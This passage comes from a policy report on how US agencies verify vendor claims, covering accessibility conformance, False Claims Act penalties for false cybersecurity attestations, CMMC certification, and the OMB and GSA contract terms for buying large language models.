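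In the fiscal 2025 survey, agencies reported 979 current "best meets" exceptions, compared with 45 for undue burden and 34 for fundamental alteration. All 979 came from eight agencies. Many of the other 52 probably also bought nonconforming products but either skipped the paperwork or lost count of the exceptions. About half of the agencies had no system for tracking these exceptions. Around two thirds did not create or maintain plans for alternative access, although the standards require agencies to provide such access.

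The rules also let agencies decide who approves an exception. In fiscal 2024, 22 respondents required no approval for the "best meets" exception. Another respondent began requiring a justification and two officials' signatures, and had granted no exceptions since. Its staff may have found better products or stopped requesting exceptions.

Many agencies buy through large indefinite-quantity contracts, which set terms for later orders and let the agency postpone checking compliance. Under the rewritten purchasing rules in *FAR Overhaul*, the agency generally need not settle exemptions before it awards such a contract. The contract must identify the products that the contractor describes as compliant and show where to find the details, and a link to a vendor's website is enough. The officials who place each order must then ensure that the product complies or document an exemption, but the only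 evidence on file may be the vendor's own claim.

### When a product turns out to be inaccessible

An agency has the most leverage before it chooses a vendor. GSA's *Play 8*, a checklist for federal buyers updated in April 2026, tells them to get an independent expert review of vendors' claims before award. It also recommends testing commercial products before award and custom ones before acceptance, and letting the agency's accessibility team halt a risky purchase. At least one agency has planned to make test results part of the competition. In a dispute that reached GAO, the congressional watchdog that hears bidders' protests, the agency had announced hands-on testing of the software vendors offered. Its scoring chart deducted points for each standard a product failed, depending on how serious the failure was.

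After award, the contract determines what the agency can do. Sample language in GSA's *Define Accessibility Criteria* requires the contractor to demonstrate the working product before final acceptance, showing where it does and does not conform, and reserves the agency's right to test it independently. GSA's *Integrate Section 508 in QASPs*, which covers the plans agencies write for monitoring contractors, suggests testing representative tasks, templates and components because testing every screen is rarely practical.

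If the product fails, the agency would normally first raise the defect with the vendor. Forty-five percent of agencies almost always do this, but 40 percent do it half the time or less. Some contracts specify the next step. The Federal Highway Administration, for example, requires contractors to correct nonconforming deliverables at no extra cost and without extending the contract. If a contractor fails to take corrective action on an order under GSA's government-wide contracts, *8.406-3 Remedies for nonconformance* allows the agency to terminate the order for cause or set a new delivery date, usually in return for a concession.

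GSA is cautious about the tougher terms. It advises buyers to consider its sample noncompliance clause only when they know the vendor can make the product conform, presumably because a reseller can't repair another company's software. *Play 8* lists penalties and repairs at the contractor's expense among its advanced steps. GSA was firmer in the fiscal 2025 assessment, recommending that agencies reject deliverables that fail the standard, require vendors to fix them at their own expense, and count accessibility when evaluating past performance.

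There seems to be no publicly documented case of a federal agency ending a contract or withholding payment because a product was inaccessible. Undocumented cases may exist, since agencies and vendors tend to settle such disputes privately, and GSA's six purchasing questions cover whether the agency raised the defect but not what happened afterward. Still, vendors have no well-known example of such a penalty to consider when deciding how much to spend on accessibility.

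People with disabilities can also file complaints against the agency, but not the vendor. A blind employee who cannot use a program complains to the agency that bought it, under the procedure for disability discrimination in federal programs. The complaint affects the vendor only if the agency passes it on. The law also allows civil actions, and the remedies provision published by GovInfo lets a court award a reasonable attorney's fee to the winning side, unless that side is the United States. In the year before the survey, 15 agencies received 136 complaints, 81 of them at a single agency, and settled or otherwise disposed of 125. The other 45 agencies reported none, which is weak evidence of satisfaction given how much federal technology fails the standard.

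### Checks that buyers share

A fault in an online platform usually affects every customer, so buyers who test separately each pay to find the same fault. The Big Ten Academic Alliance's *Testing* describes a program through which university libraries share this cost. The alliance, a group of US universities, began the program in 2017, and three other library networks have since joined. The program, now called the Library Accessibility Alliance, hires an accessibility company, Deque, and a consulting group at Michigan State University to evaluate products that its members own or are considering.

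The alliance typically selects two vendors a month. It gives the evaluators a fixed number of hours and a list of ordinary tasks, such as searching, filtering the results and opening an item. They don't look for every barrier, so a short list of faults does not show that a product is accessible. The vendor gets the evaluation free, with a call to discuss it, and can submit a written response. The alliance publishes the evaluation and any response, so any library can compare a vendor's accessibility report with an outside audit that it did not have to commission. The vendor's response is another attestation, however, and if the vendor promises a repair, someone has to test the product again to check that it was made.

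The University of Washington combines a quick test of its own with a score for the vendor's report. According to UW Libraries' *Libraries E-Resource Accessibility Testing*, a tester tries to run a search, select a result and use it, all without a mouse. Each task that fails adds a point. The report then earns up to seven more:

- up to two for leaving fields blank or vague;
- up to three for its ratings and explanations, with the full three possible if every row reads "supports" or "not applicable" without comment;
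- two if it disagrees with the keyboard test.

The total ranges from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk. A platform could score 6 (1 + 0 + 3 + 2) if one keyboard task fails and its vendor completed the form but rated every row "supports" without explanation. The same product would score much lower if the vendor admitted the keyboard fault and described its testing, so this method rewards candor, as WebAIM's suggested scoring does.

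The rubric directs scorers to the wrong WCAG criterion for checking whether the report agrees with the keyboard test. It cites 1.3.1, which concerns whether software can detect the structure of a page, instead of 2.1.1, which covers keyboard use. A scorer who follows the instructions literally could penalize an accurate report or miss a false one. The error does not affect the rest of the method. Products that fail the keyboard test or have poor reports go through a fuller evaluation, and the university may decline to renew them.

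Federal agencies share less. GSA has built a test version of a central repository for vendors' accessibility reports, but as of its March 2026 assessment, it had not opened the repository for general use. GSA plans to use it to validate reports as well as store them. Without validation, it would mainly give more agencies faster access to the same unverified claims. *Play 8* suggests a more useful kind of sharing, in which one agency accepts another's finding that a product conforms if that other agency used an approved test process and, where applicable, certified testers.

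### Signs of improvement

Federal figures do not show whether any of this has made products better. The share of agencies' most-viewed public web pages that fully conformed rose from 23 percent in fiscal 2024 to 37 percent in fiscal 2025, but GSA warns against comparing the years because fewer organizations responded and fewer of them reported that they could not test. The pages are also mostly the agencies' own. Deadlines for repairing accessibility defects look more promising. About 70 percent of agencies set none, but 80 to 90 percent of the rest reported usually meeting theirs. Agencies that set deadlines were probably more committed to begin with, so others might not do as well if they set them too.

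The clearest examples come from libraries, where a buyer named specific faults and had a renewal coming up. One is the improved product that a librarian described to Tucker and colleagues. In another, a vendor fixed problems that the University of Washington had reported. The vendor then refused to commit in its contract to full compliance by a federal deadline, and the university canceled the subscription. The university has been more flexible with a database that its business students use heavily. That vendor's lawyers argued that the federal rule did not apply to their product, and the university accepted a general promise of effort and renewed for one year.

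## Do penalties for false statements make vendors truthful?

A vendor with an inaccurate accessibility report usually risks nothing worse than losing a customer. The US government has gone much further in cybersecurity, where contractors accused of misstating how well they protect government data have paid millions of dollars, part of which has gone to insiders who reported them. If heavy penalties were enough to make attestations accurate, defense suppliers' statements about their own security should be among the most reliable any vendor makes.

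### How the False Claims Act works

The penalties come from the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 after contractors billed the Union Army for worthless or nonexistent goods. A vendor is liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for payment and the falsehood is material, meaning important enough to affect the government's decision to pay.

A claim can be false because of what it states or what it leaves out. *Escobar at Ten* (Benedetto, McHale and Schapiro, 2026), a review of the case law by attorneys at the firm WilmerHale, illustrates the first kind with a contractor that bills for gunpowder and delivers sawdust. The Supreme Court set the rule for omissions in 2016 in *Universal Health Services, Inc. v. United States*, which lawyers call *Escobar* after a patient's stepfather who was among those who sued. A Massachusetts clinic had billed Medicaid, the public health program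 for poor and disabled people, for counseling, though according to the complaint, 23 of its employees had no license to provide it. Writing for a unanimous Court, Thomas (2016) reasoned that the clinic's billing codes named specific services, so anyone reading them would wrongly assume that qualified staff had provided them. Such a half-truth can make a claim false if it conceals the breach of a material requirement.

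The law defines knowledge broadly. It covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so a vendor that signs a form without checking anything may be liable even if it hoped the form was right. An honest mistake, even a careless one, does not make a vendor liable unless the carelessness amounts to recklessness. In 2023 the Supreme Court added that knowledge depends on what the vendor itself believed. As Benedetto and colleagues explain, pharmacy chains had reported their full retail prices as their "usual and customary" ones while selling many drugs at a discount. They could not defend themselves with a reasonable reading of that phrase if they had not believed that reading at the time.

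Materiality is the hardest of these elements to predict. A falsehood is material if it has a "natural tendency to influence" payment or could influence it, and Thomas called the standard "demanding". If the government buys guns and forgets to specify that they must shoot, a seller of guns that do not shoot is still liable, because any reasonable person would see that this matters. But if a contract for health services also requires American-made staplers, a clinic does not commit fraud just by using foreign ones. Labeling a requirement a condition of payment is evidence that it is material, but the label alone does not make it so. The government's conduct is also evidence. If an agency pays in full despite knowing about a breach, that is "very strong evidence" that the requirement was not material.

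Lower courts have made similar distinctions. Benedetto and colleagues describe a security company that billed for guards at an airbase in Iraq who had not passed the marksmanship test required by the contract. An appeals court thought it common sense that the government would care whether its guards could shoot straight. Another court found inflated headcount data in a military logistics contract unimportant because the numbers did not affect what the government paid.

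Under this test, agencies that tolerate breaches make later breaches harder to punish. A vendor sued over a false accessibility report could point to GSA's finding that agencies frequently buy technology that does not fully conform. The same applies to AI contracts. Federal buyers now have instructions to mark certain terms as material, which will help in court, but probably not much if the agency keeps paying after it learns of a violation.

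A liable vendor owes three times the government's damages plus a penalty for each false claim. When *Escobar* was decided, the statutory maximum was $10,000 per claim before adjustment for inflation. A vendor that sends monthly invoices for five years submits 60 claims.

The Act also rewards people for reporting violations. A private person can sue on the government's behalf by filing a sealed complaint and giving the evidence to the Justice Department. The seal lasts at least 60 days, and courts can extend it while the department decides whether to take over the case. If the department takes over, the whistleblower normally receives 15 to 25 percent of the proceeds. If it declines and the whistleblower wins alone, the share is 25 to 30 percent. An employer that fires someone for such a suit has to reinstate them with double back pay. Courts generally dismiss suits that only repeat news reports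 or public hearings, so the rewards go mostly to people with new information.

Whistleblowers bring most False Claims Act cases. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports 1,297 new whistleblower suits in that year, a record, compared with 401 investigations that the government opened. This matters for requirements that a buyer cannot observe from outside, because a supplier's security staff know whether its systems match its paperwork.

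### The MORSECORP case

The defense contractor MORSECORP had contracts with the Army and the Air Force that required all the controls in Special Publication 800-171, a federal standard for protecting sensitive but unclassified information. Suppliers scored themselves against this standard and reported the result to the Defense Department. Scores start at 110 and drop for each control a supplier has not put in place, to a minimum of −203.

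In January 2021, MORSECORP reported a score of 104. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its score was actually −142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. The Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* lists these events among the facts the company admitted in the settlement.

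The company also admitted that it had not fully implemented the required controls between January 2018 and February 2023. Leaving some of them out could have led to significant exploitation of its network or theft of defense information. Until January 2021, it had no consolidated written security plan for each of its systems, although the contracts required one. For more than four years, it used an email host without making sure the host met federal security requirements.

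MORSECORP paid $4.6 million, of which the whistleblower received $851,000, or 18.5 percent. He was the company's head of security, according to Foley's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*.

The admitted facts show that MORSECORP knew from July 2022 that its reported score of 104 was wrong and left it in place, but not that it knew this when it reported the score. In *For Better or Morse*, Byers, Chao and colleagues (2025) describe this as the first settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its self-assessed score after an outside assessment produced a lower one. The Justice Department's account mentions no stolen data, and the law did not require any harm, because the government had paid for protection it was not getting.

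In May 2025, a defense contractor and the company that had bought its cybersecurity business paid $8.4 million to settle similar allegations. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, notes that the buyer inherited the liability with the business. The Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026) reports a payment of $2,042,518 over a single Defense Department contract. In November 2026, the aerospace firm ILC Dover and its affiliate ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million over contracts with the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA, which *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M* (Smoak 2026) calls a record. Companies can settle without admitting liability. *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (Starks 2026) reports that ILC's parent company said it had not admitted liability and had resolved the problems before settling.

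There seems to be no public settlement over a vendor's claims about an AI system. Fina and Suzor (2025), in *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement*, expect the risk to grow. They note that the potential value of federal AI contracts rose from about $356 million in fiscal 2022 to $4.6 billion in fiscal 2023, and that limited oversight makes it easier to misrepresent what a product can do. The lack of settlements is weak evidence that AI vendors have been truthful, because MORSECORP settled more than four years after reporting its score, and most large AI contracts are newer than that.

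### How likely does detection have to be?

The benefits agency's vendor could profit from skipping its accuracy work because a penalty was unlikely, and the same reasoning applies to false statements. Let *G* be what a vendor gains from a false statement, for example the cost of the security work it skips. Let *L* be what it loses if the government establishes liability, and *p* the probability that this happens. Lying pays when

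*G* > *p* × *L*.

If a vendor gains $1 million by lying and would lose $10 million if caught, the chance of being caught has to exceed 10 percent before lying costs more, on average, than it gains. A loss of that size could come from $3 million in damages, tripled to $9 million, plus a $10,000 penalty for each of 100 false invoices.

The probability *p* is smaller than the chance that an employee or auditor notices the lie, because someone must also report it, and the government or the whistleblower must then prove that the statement was false, knowing and material. If noticing, reporting and proving the lie each have a 50 percent chance, *p* is 0.5³, or 12.5 percent, which barely deters the vendor in the example.

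In cybersecurity the real figure is probably much lower. In *Top DOJ False Claims Act Official Confirms Significant Upward Trajectory in Cybersecurity*, the lawyer McLean reports that a Justice Department official counted nine cybersecurity settlements in one year, worth $52 million in total. According to Schoemaker, more than 80,000 companies fall under the Defense Department's security rules. If only one in ten had a materially false attestation on file, nine settlements a year would give each of those companies about a 0.1 percent annual chance of a settlement. To deter a vendor at that rate, *L* would have to be around 900 times *G*.

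This estimate is crude. Settlements lag years behind the conduct, and a false score that stays on file for five years gives an insider five years to report it. The vendor's loss also includes legal fees and perhaps future contracts, and executives may fear a rare disaster more than the arithmetic justifies. But some of the nine settlements may have involved companies outside the defense industry, which would make the rate for defense suppliers lower. Only very large corrections would bring the estimate near 10 percent.

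The model also applies to a vendor that discovers its mistake later. The Justice Department reduces damages or penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. Suppose that disclosure cut the multiple in the example from three to two and removed the penalties per invoice, so that the vendor would pay $6 million for certain. Staying silent would cost *p* × $10 million on average. A purely calculating vendor would therefore confess only if it thought the chance of exposure was above 60 percent, so a discount on the penalty cannot do much on its own where exposure is rare.

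### From self-assessment to certification

Self-assessments were often wrong. The Defense Department at first asked suppliers only to attest that they were secure. Schoemaker cites a 2019 audit of nine contractors, which found that they were not meeting many of the required controls, including some of the most basic. A 2022 report on audits of 117 suppliers found hundreds of requirements still unmet. If the auditors checked all 110 controls at each supplier, however, several hundred failures would be only a few percent of the 12,870 checks. As with accessibility reports, most of the individual answers could have been right even if few suppliers fully complied.

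A survey of 300 defense suppliers in the same year found much worse results. Seventy percent said they had assessed themselves as compliant, but only 13 percent met the minimum requirements. Even if every supplier that met the requirements had claimed compliance, at least four out of five claims were wrong. A survey is weaker evidence than an audit, but the gap is large.

The False Claims Act applied to all of these suppliers, but the threat of penalties had not been enough to make their attestations accurate. That threat was less visible then, because the Justice Department began its dedicated effort against cybersecurity fraud only in October 2021. No one seems to have measured whether self-assessments became more accurate as the settlements accumulated.

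The Defense Department decided to check more suppliers instead of relying on the threat of penalties. Its program, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), originally called for on-site validation of most suppliers before they could win a contract. Suppliers and agencies objected to the burden. Frank Kendall, who later became Secretary of the Air Force, argued that private assessors would be deciding who could bid, which is the government's job. After about 850 public comments, the department cut the number of suppliers needing an outside audit from 221,286 to 78,085. Certification also creates conflicts of interest, because suppliers choose and pay their assessors.

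The consultancy Summit 7's *Why the RFO Ended DFARS 7019 and 7020* explains that the contract rule for CMMC took effect on November 10, 2025. In February 2026, the department stopped requiring the kind of self-assessed score that MORSECORP had filed. Government teams still carry out the medium- and high-confidence assessments. The program's second phase was due to begin on November 10, 2026, and to make outside certification a usual condition for contracts involving sensitive information.

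The program still uses attestation. Suppliers at the lowest level, who handle only basic contract information, assess themselves against 15 requirements on a pass/fail basis. They must also file an affirmation of compliance every year, according to Miles & Stockbridge's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR 'Overhaul'*. An affirmation gives the Justice Department a dated statement to prosecute if it proves false. Certification at the higher levels makes it more likely that someone will discover noncompliance, so the two work better together than either would alone. But the rules exclude purchases consisting only of commercial off-the-shelf products, so an agency that buys a standard AI assistant could get neither an affirmation nor a certification.

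### The civilian government drops its form

Civilian agencies used a lighter version of the same approach. After hackers reached federal agencies through updates to SolarWinds software, the White House required agencies to collect a signed Secure Software Development Attestation Form from their software vendors. On the form, the vendor stated that it followed certain practices when writing its software. Most agencies had no way to watch a vendor write code.

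The requirement ended on January 23, 2026, when *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), a memo from the director of the White House budget office, rescinded the two earlier memos behind the form. Vought called the process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security, kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own risks, and ignored insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the form and may require vendors to supply a list of their software's components on request.

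The complaint about burden is open to dispute. Lipner, who directs the software industry group SAFECode, wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that his organization had not found the form especially burdensome. He said any company with a mature security program would almost certainly meet the underlying standard and produce the evidence as part of its ordinary work. If he is right, the burden fell mainly on companies without such a program, the ones the government most needed to hear from. SAFECode worried instead that the form covered too few of the recommended practices.

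"Unproven" is a fairer criticism, but it applies to both sides. The memo gives no figures on the form's cost or whether it improved security, and the government-wide process had been running only since 2024. Vought also wrote that each agency should validate its providers' security, which would be better than collecting signatures. But agencies may not do so, since they have often failed to verify accessibility even where the law requires conformance. The law firm Morrison Foerster expects the agency-by-agency approach to create more uncertainty for sellers (*OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements*, 2026). If an agency drops the form without replacing it, vendors make one less specific statement that could be false for the purposes of the False Claims Act.

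### Vague terms and cautious vendors

The wording of a requirement affects both *p* and *L*. Suppose the benefits agency's contract obliges the vendor to run the 1,000-question accuracy test before every model update and report the score. If the vendor skips the test and makes up a score, its own records will show that the statement was false. If the contract instead requires only "reasonable efforts" to test the assistant, a vendor that tried 20 questions can argue that its efforts were reasonable. The government would then have to prove that they were not, and that the vendor knew this or recklessly ignored it.

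Damages are also harder to establish under the vague term. It is unclear how much testing the agency paid for, so it is also unclear how much less it received, which is the amount a court would triple. Suppose that under either term there is a 40 percent chance that someone reports the violation. Under the specific term, the government has a 60 percent chance of proving its case, and the vendor loses $10 million if it does. Under the vague term, those figures fall to 10 percent and $4 million. The expected penalty drops from $2.4 million to $160,000. If the vendor could gain $1 million by not testing, it would test under the specific term but not under the vague one.

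Benedetto and colleagues found that courts have repeatedly accepted billing codes and other concrete statements as the basis for liability but have rejected generic certifications. Vague statements do not protect vendors completely. An internal email calling the testing inadequate could show what the vendor really believed, though prosecutors would have to find it first.

Some critics of heavy liability would object that it causes this vagueness. A vendor can be punished only for what it says, so its lawyers will remove numbers, add qualifications and replace commitments with "reasonable efforts". The lawyers may also discourage it from looking for problems. MORSECORP's consultant produced the clearest evidence against the company, so another contractor might decide not to hire one. The buyer would then receive fewer false statements but also less information.

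The law partly addresses this objection. Deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge, so a vendor that refuses to look can still be liable, and half-truths can be penalized as heavily as lies. Companies that disclose their violations and cooperate can pay less. The stronger reply is that the buyer can decide what the vendor has to state. MORSECORP could not write that its security was reasonable, because the Defense Department's system required a number between −203 and 110. If a form requires a score, the test used and the date, a vendor has to answer, refuse openly or lie.

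Requiring complete answers works only if the buyer is willing to reject incomplete ones and vendors want the contract enough to comply. It also does little for documents that vendors publish voluntarily, such as AI system cards, because nobody can insist on a particular line and a cautious lawyer can delete it. An agency that relies on a claim in such a document could copy it into the contract before the award, along with the figure and the test that produced it. If the vendor objects to including its own published figure, the agency at least has some evidence of how much the vendor trusts it.

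## What do AI purchasing rules require vendors to show?

Two federal documents determine most of what an AI vendor must put in writing for a US agency. One is a memo in which the White House budget office tells agencies what to request. The other is GSA's standard contract clause for purchases that involve LLMs. Both deal with how truthful and unbiased a model is, but neither sets a maximum rate of false answers.

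### What the budget office tells agencies to request

The budget office's April 2025 memo, which calls for "clear and specific requirements", gives general guidance on buying AI but doesn't cover some ordinary software. According to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*, the test is whether the product is widely sold to the public, rather than customized for government, and whether it has substantial uses other than its AI. A word processor with a drafting feature would probably be exempt, but the benefits agency's assistant would not, because all it does is answer questions with an LLM.

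A second memo deals with what models say. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that requires agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under the first, a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Under the other, it must be a neutral tool that does not slant its answers toward an ideology. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, explained to agencies how to put the order into their contracts. Every solicitation for an LLM must now request at least four things:

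- an acceptable use policy, in which the developer distinguishes appropriate from inappropriate uses;
- a system card, or a similar card on the model or its data;
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough.

A vendor could probably meet this minimum with documents it already publishes and an email address. Only the card is likely to contain evidence about behavior, and the developer chooses which test results to include. A card reporting false answers to 12 percent of questions would satisfy the request as well as one reporting 2 percent. The agency must then decide whether the model complies with the principles, but the memo sets no passing score.

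Agencies can ask for more if their intended use of the model requires it, and Vought suggests that this may apply to tools for the public. The benefits agency could therefore ask how the developer's training affects factual accuracy, which outputs the developer filters, and what standing instructions the model receives about questions with disputed answers. It could also ask for the vendor's bias test results and methods. One method uses pairs of prompts on political topics. For example, a tester might ask for a short speech in favor of a tax cut and another against it, then check whether the model writes both as readily. If the vendor resells another company's model, the agency can ask what the vendor has added, such as filters.

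Vought advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, forcing vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its answers. The benefits agency loses little by not seeing the weights, because it has no good way to work out from billions of numbers how often the assistant gives false answers. It would learn more by asking the assistant questions.

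The memo also recommends that agencies mark these requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. But the requirements are mostly to supply information. A vendor would be in serious trouble for withholding its system card or making up the scores in it, but would comply by supplying an honest card for a mediocre model.

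Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Where practicable, they should also add the requirements to existing contracts, at the latest before extending them. The memo lapses on December 11, 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise. If the benefits agency signed a five-year contract this month, the terms would bind the vendor for about four years after the memo expired, but an agency buying in 2028 might not have to include them.

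### Three versions of one clause

GSA published the first draft of its own contract language on March 6, 2026 and a revision on June 17 (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). Comparing the two shows what GSA gave up and kept.

The March text, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". It banned foreign AI systems and components, and would have stopped vendors from applying their own policies on what a model refuses to do. Vendors had to make "commercial efforts" to ensure their systems followed the unbiased AI principles. On request, they had to provide existing commercial documents that demonstrated compliance, including their methods of testing for bias. The government could test the deployed system at any time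 with its own benchmarks, which it did not have to reveal, and suspend use until the vendor fixed any problems. If the government terminated a contract over the principles, the vendor would owe the reasonable costs of taking the system out of service, with no upper limit.

Sellers disliked much of this. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), a vendors' association, warned that needlessly burdensome terms could drive companies out of the government market and leave agencies less secure.

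GSA narrowed the clause in its June draft. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares the two versions. The clause would now apply only where an LLM processed government data, and it would exempt models embedded in common commercial products and those incidental to the purchase. It would require vendors to "maximize" the use of American-controlled models instead of banning foreign ones. Vendors would owe decommissioning costs, up to a cap, only if they failed to fix a problem after written notice. They would not have to disclose source code, weights or trade secrets.

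The June draft was stricter in one respect because GSA dropped the phrase "commercial efforts", so the vendor had to ensure that the model was developed and monitored according to the principles. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported major objections from Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, including objections to the principles.

GSA received more than 75 comments and released the final text at the end of September through a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own regulations before it completes formal rulemaking. As Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, contracting officers could use the clause at once and could choose to add it to existing contracts. It became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. It stays in force until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulations,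 which will require another round of public comment.

The final clause covers some products that the June draft exempted. In June, GSA gave a word processor with a built-in LLM as an example of an exempt product, but the final version expressly covers LLM-enabled document and productivity tools if the LLM is a material feature. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* says the clause does not apply to a contract when the vendor uses an LLM only in its own internal systems. It also reports that GSA planned to add the clause on November 6 to the Multiple Award Schedule, its large set of pre-negotiated contracts with commercial suppliers.

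There seems to be no public case yet of an agency testing or suspending a model, or ending an order, under the clause. That is unsurprising after less than seven weeks.

### From "truthful" to "reasonable efforts"

The biggest change concerns factual answers. The March draft required that the system "must be truthful", but the vendor only had to make commercial efforts to make it so. The final version requires the contractor to "use reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" to answer factual questions and to prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity.

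This promise covers the vendor's work, not the model's answers. Suppose the benefits agency puts its 1,000 eligibility questions to the assistant, and 200 of the answers are false. If the vendor has records of careful tuning and testing, it has probably kept its promise. Another vendor might do no tuning or testing and get only 20 answers wrong because it happened to license a better model. That vendor would technically be in breach, although an agency would probably not pursue it.

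One phrase may be stricter, because the reasonable-efforts qualifier doesn't cover it. Later in the same sentence is a requirement that the contractor "must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Read literally, this requires the company itself to acknowledge uncertainty, which makes little sense. It looks like a leftover from the March draft, where the subject was the AI system. If a court applied it to the model's answers, it would be the only unqualified requirement for how the model behaves, and most models would sometimes violate it.

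*'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that vendors must still supply, on request, documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles", although GSA removed the list of principles. The list remains in the executive order, which still binds agencies. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, told Will that the changes reflect how unworkable the requirement is "both technically and contractually".

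Every LLM sometimes states falsehoods, so an absolute duty to be truthful would put every vendor in breach as soon as it started work. Officials could then choose which vendors to punish. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, considers the final wording less open to political abuse for this reason, though he thinks an administration could still pressure a vendor by interpreting "objectivity" broadly.

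GSA could have required vendors to meet a numerical limit, rather than demanding either perfection or effort. A limit of 3 percent on a fixed set of questions, for example, is achievable and leaves officials much less room to play favorites. A single number would hardly work for every agency, since a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents needs different tests from one that answers questions about benefits, but GSA could have required each agency to set its own.

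The clause helps an agency that does so, because it overrides conflicting terms in the vendor's license or online terms of service. Under the general federal rules, a license attached to the contract outranks the specification. GSA's June draft gives the clause priority by treating it as part of the schedule of supplies and services, which ranks first among the contract's documents. The clause doesn't protect the benefits agency's 3 percent limit in this way, but the agency could write the limit into the schedule too.

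### Tests, notices and suspensions

The government kept its right to run automated assessments of a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. This may be the most important term in the clause, because the evidence would come from the buyer. The March draft required the vendor to provide the tools and interfaces for testing the live system, but the final version requires only its best efforts to provide them, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post by a writer on technology management.

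A test needs a definition of failure, and some of these categories lack one. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she does not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means and that it could mean very different things to different people. Even "truthfulness" has no passing score. If the government's own test found 6 percent of answers false, the agency would learn something useful about the assistant but could not show that the vendor had exceeded a limit.

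The agency could still stop using the product. The final clause lets the government suspend use of the LLM "at any time" and omits the June draft's wording about resuming use once the vendor had satisfactorily addressed the performance issues. An agency therefore doesn't need to prove a breach. Suspension also hurts the agency, which then has to answer the public's questions some other way, so the threat is more credible when the vendor has a close competitor.

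The vendor must also notify the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that increases bias, weakens the model's safeguards or makes its answers less truthful. The notice has to describe the change, its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and what harm it found. This would give the agency much better information than a new version number. But the seven days start only when the vendor identifies the problem. If a vendor updates its model on May 1 and discovers on June 20 that false answers have doubled, its notice is due on June 27, eight weeks after the public began to receive the worse answers. A vendor that never compares the old model with the new one may never have anything to report. Accessibility reports have the same weakness because they rule out only known defects.

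The vendor has 72 hours to tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause itself. The vendor is the first to decide whether a violation is material. Failing to report one could turn a contract dispute into a false claim, but only if someone finds out.

If the agency terminates for cause, the vendor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25 percent of the value of the affected order. Suppose the assistant costs $2 million, and the agency spends $700,000 shutting it down and moving its records elsewhere. The vendor owes at most $500,000, so the agency pays at least $200,000. The cap makes the risk easier for a small vendor to bear, but when a system is expensive to remove, a smaller order leaves the agency paying more of the removal cost.

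### Where the rules demand a result

The table below covers the main terms of the budget office's memo and of GSA's final clause, as Will, Wiley's alert and Zava describe the clause. It lists the remedies that seem to fit each term best. The ordinary right to terminate for cause applies to every term.

| Property | Evidence demanded | Who produces it | Remedy | What the vendor owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
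| Model follows the unbiased AI principles (memo) | Use policy, card, user resources, feedback channel | Mostly the developer | Termination if the vendor refuses to correct a violation | Documents |
| Model answers factual questions accurately | Documents and test methods, on request | Vendor | Suspension, or termination with capped costs | Reasonable efforts |
| Deployed system is truthful, safe and unbiased | Results of automated tests | Government | Suspension | Best efforts to make testing possible |
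| Safeguards and truthfulness survive a change | Notice within seven days of identifying a decline | Vendor | Suspension | A document |
| Replacement model suits the agency's work | Trial access for 30 days (major version) or 15 (minor) | Vendor gives access, agency tests | Suspension | Reasonable efforts |
| Subcontractors comply | Attestations and records of due diligence | Subcontractors and vendor | Termination for cause | Documents and best efforts |
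| Vendor deletes government data when the contract ends | Written record of deletion | Vendor | Termination comes too late, so damages | A result |

Only the last row sets a requirement for a definite result, and it concerns the vendor's conduct rather than the model's. The government can hardly observe that conduct. It could measure truthfulness, but there it requires only efforts and documents. There is some logic to this, because a vendor fully controls whether it deletes a file and can promise to do so without taking on a risk it does not understand, while nobody fully controls what an LLM says.

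GSA made similar concessions for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. In March, it wanted a summary of the steps, including why the system sent a request to one model rather than another. The final clause requires a summary only of actions that the system performs and records. In the text, GSA also acknowledges that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". This sensible caveat keeps buyers from treating the summary as proof of how the system reached a decision.

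### California and the European Union

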